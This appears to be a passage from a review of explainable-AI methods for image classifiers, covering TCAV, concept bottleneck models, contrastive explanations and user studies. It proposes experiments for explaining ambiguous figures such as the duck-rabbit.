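The main work in using TCAV is collecting examples of every concept. For direction this is fairly easy, because mirroring a picture of a left-facing head produces a right-facing one with the same animal and style. But TCAV tests only the concepts somebody thought of. If the network relies on the pond and nobody supplies pictures of ponds, the pond will not appear in the explanation.

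A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first estimates a list of named concepts, such as "has a bill", "has long ears" and "front on the left", and then chooses the label from those estimates alone. A user can correct one estimate and see whether the answer changes. The basic design needs people to label every concept in the training pictures. Ambivision has labels for eye position and gaze direction, but it is small for training such a model.

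Ambiguous figures create a further difficulty for this design. For the duck-rabbit, the model might estimate a 50 per cent chance of a bill and a 50 per cent chance that the animal faces left. Those estimates fit the two real readings, a duck facing left and a rabbit facing right, but they fit a duck facing right and a rabbit facing left equally well. A useful bottleneck would have to record which concepts go together, perhaps by keeping a separate list for each reading.

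*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) builds contrastive explanations from understandable concepts that distinguish one class from another, and checks whether the explanations stay the same length when a picture is noisy or rotated. Stability is a sensible goal for ordinary photographs, but a good explanation of a duck-rabbit should sometimes change when the picture is rotated, because a small rotation can change which animal people and models report.

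### What people can learn from an explanation

People's ratings can be a poor guide to whether an explanation reveals a flaw. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. The explanation for each decision was a set of five other pictures that the AI treated as similar. If all five shared a feature with the original, such as the direction the person was facing, this suggested that the AI had used that feature.

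| Feature | Average rating if all five pictures match | Average rating if only some match |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person is turned | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The ratings ran from 0 to 100. People evidently cared about direction, which gives some support to the idea that direction is a meaningful concept in an explanation. They did not penalise the AI for relying on the background, although an instruction video had warned them that pictures could be too similar. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, and 14 preferred matching ones. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have rated how relevant each feature was to danger rather than how the AI had used it.

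Judging the arrow examples by eye carries the same risk. A map that covers only the badger looks better than one that also covers the pigeon, whether or not the network used the highlighted pixels. Williamson and colleagues cite a 2021 study, HIVE, as evidence that visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong.

In other studies, people perform tasks with a concept instead of only rating it. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five candidate explanations matched it. They also used one or two words to describe each concept they recognised, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people had to find the picture that did not belong to a concept. In one set, the odd one out was both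 the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept.

These tasks test whether people recognise a concept, which they must do to learn anything from it, but not whether the concept helps them understand why a network produced one reading rather than another. No published study appears to have tested contrastive or concept-based explanations with users on ambiguous figures.

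Selvaraju and colleagues ran an experiment that would adapt well to ambiguous images. They took photographs that each contained two kinds of object, made an explanation map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which object the map showed. People were right 61 per cent of the time with a sharper version of Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with an older method. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the better maps were hard to interpret, although the objects were separate.

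For merged animals, researchers could show people two unlabelled maps of the same picture and ask which explains the penguin and which explains the horse. They should choose the pictures at random and compare single maps with contrastive ones. To test the effect of arrows, they should explain the same unmarked pictures with both networks, using only pictures that both networks answer the same way. Otherwise, the more accurate network's explanations might seem better just because its answers are. Selvaraju and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared trust in two networks, using only pictures that both had labelled correctly.

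A separate test should check the maps against the networks. If a map is accurate, covering the regions it marks as favouring the penguin should move the network's answer towards the horse more than covering random regions of the same size. To test whether an explanation conveys a relation, researchers could show it to people and ask them to predict the network's answer after an edit, such as turning the penguin's head the other way. A map of important pixels gives little help with that prediction, but an explanation that correctly includes the direction of the head should help.
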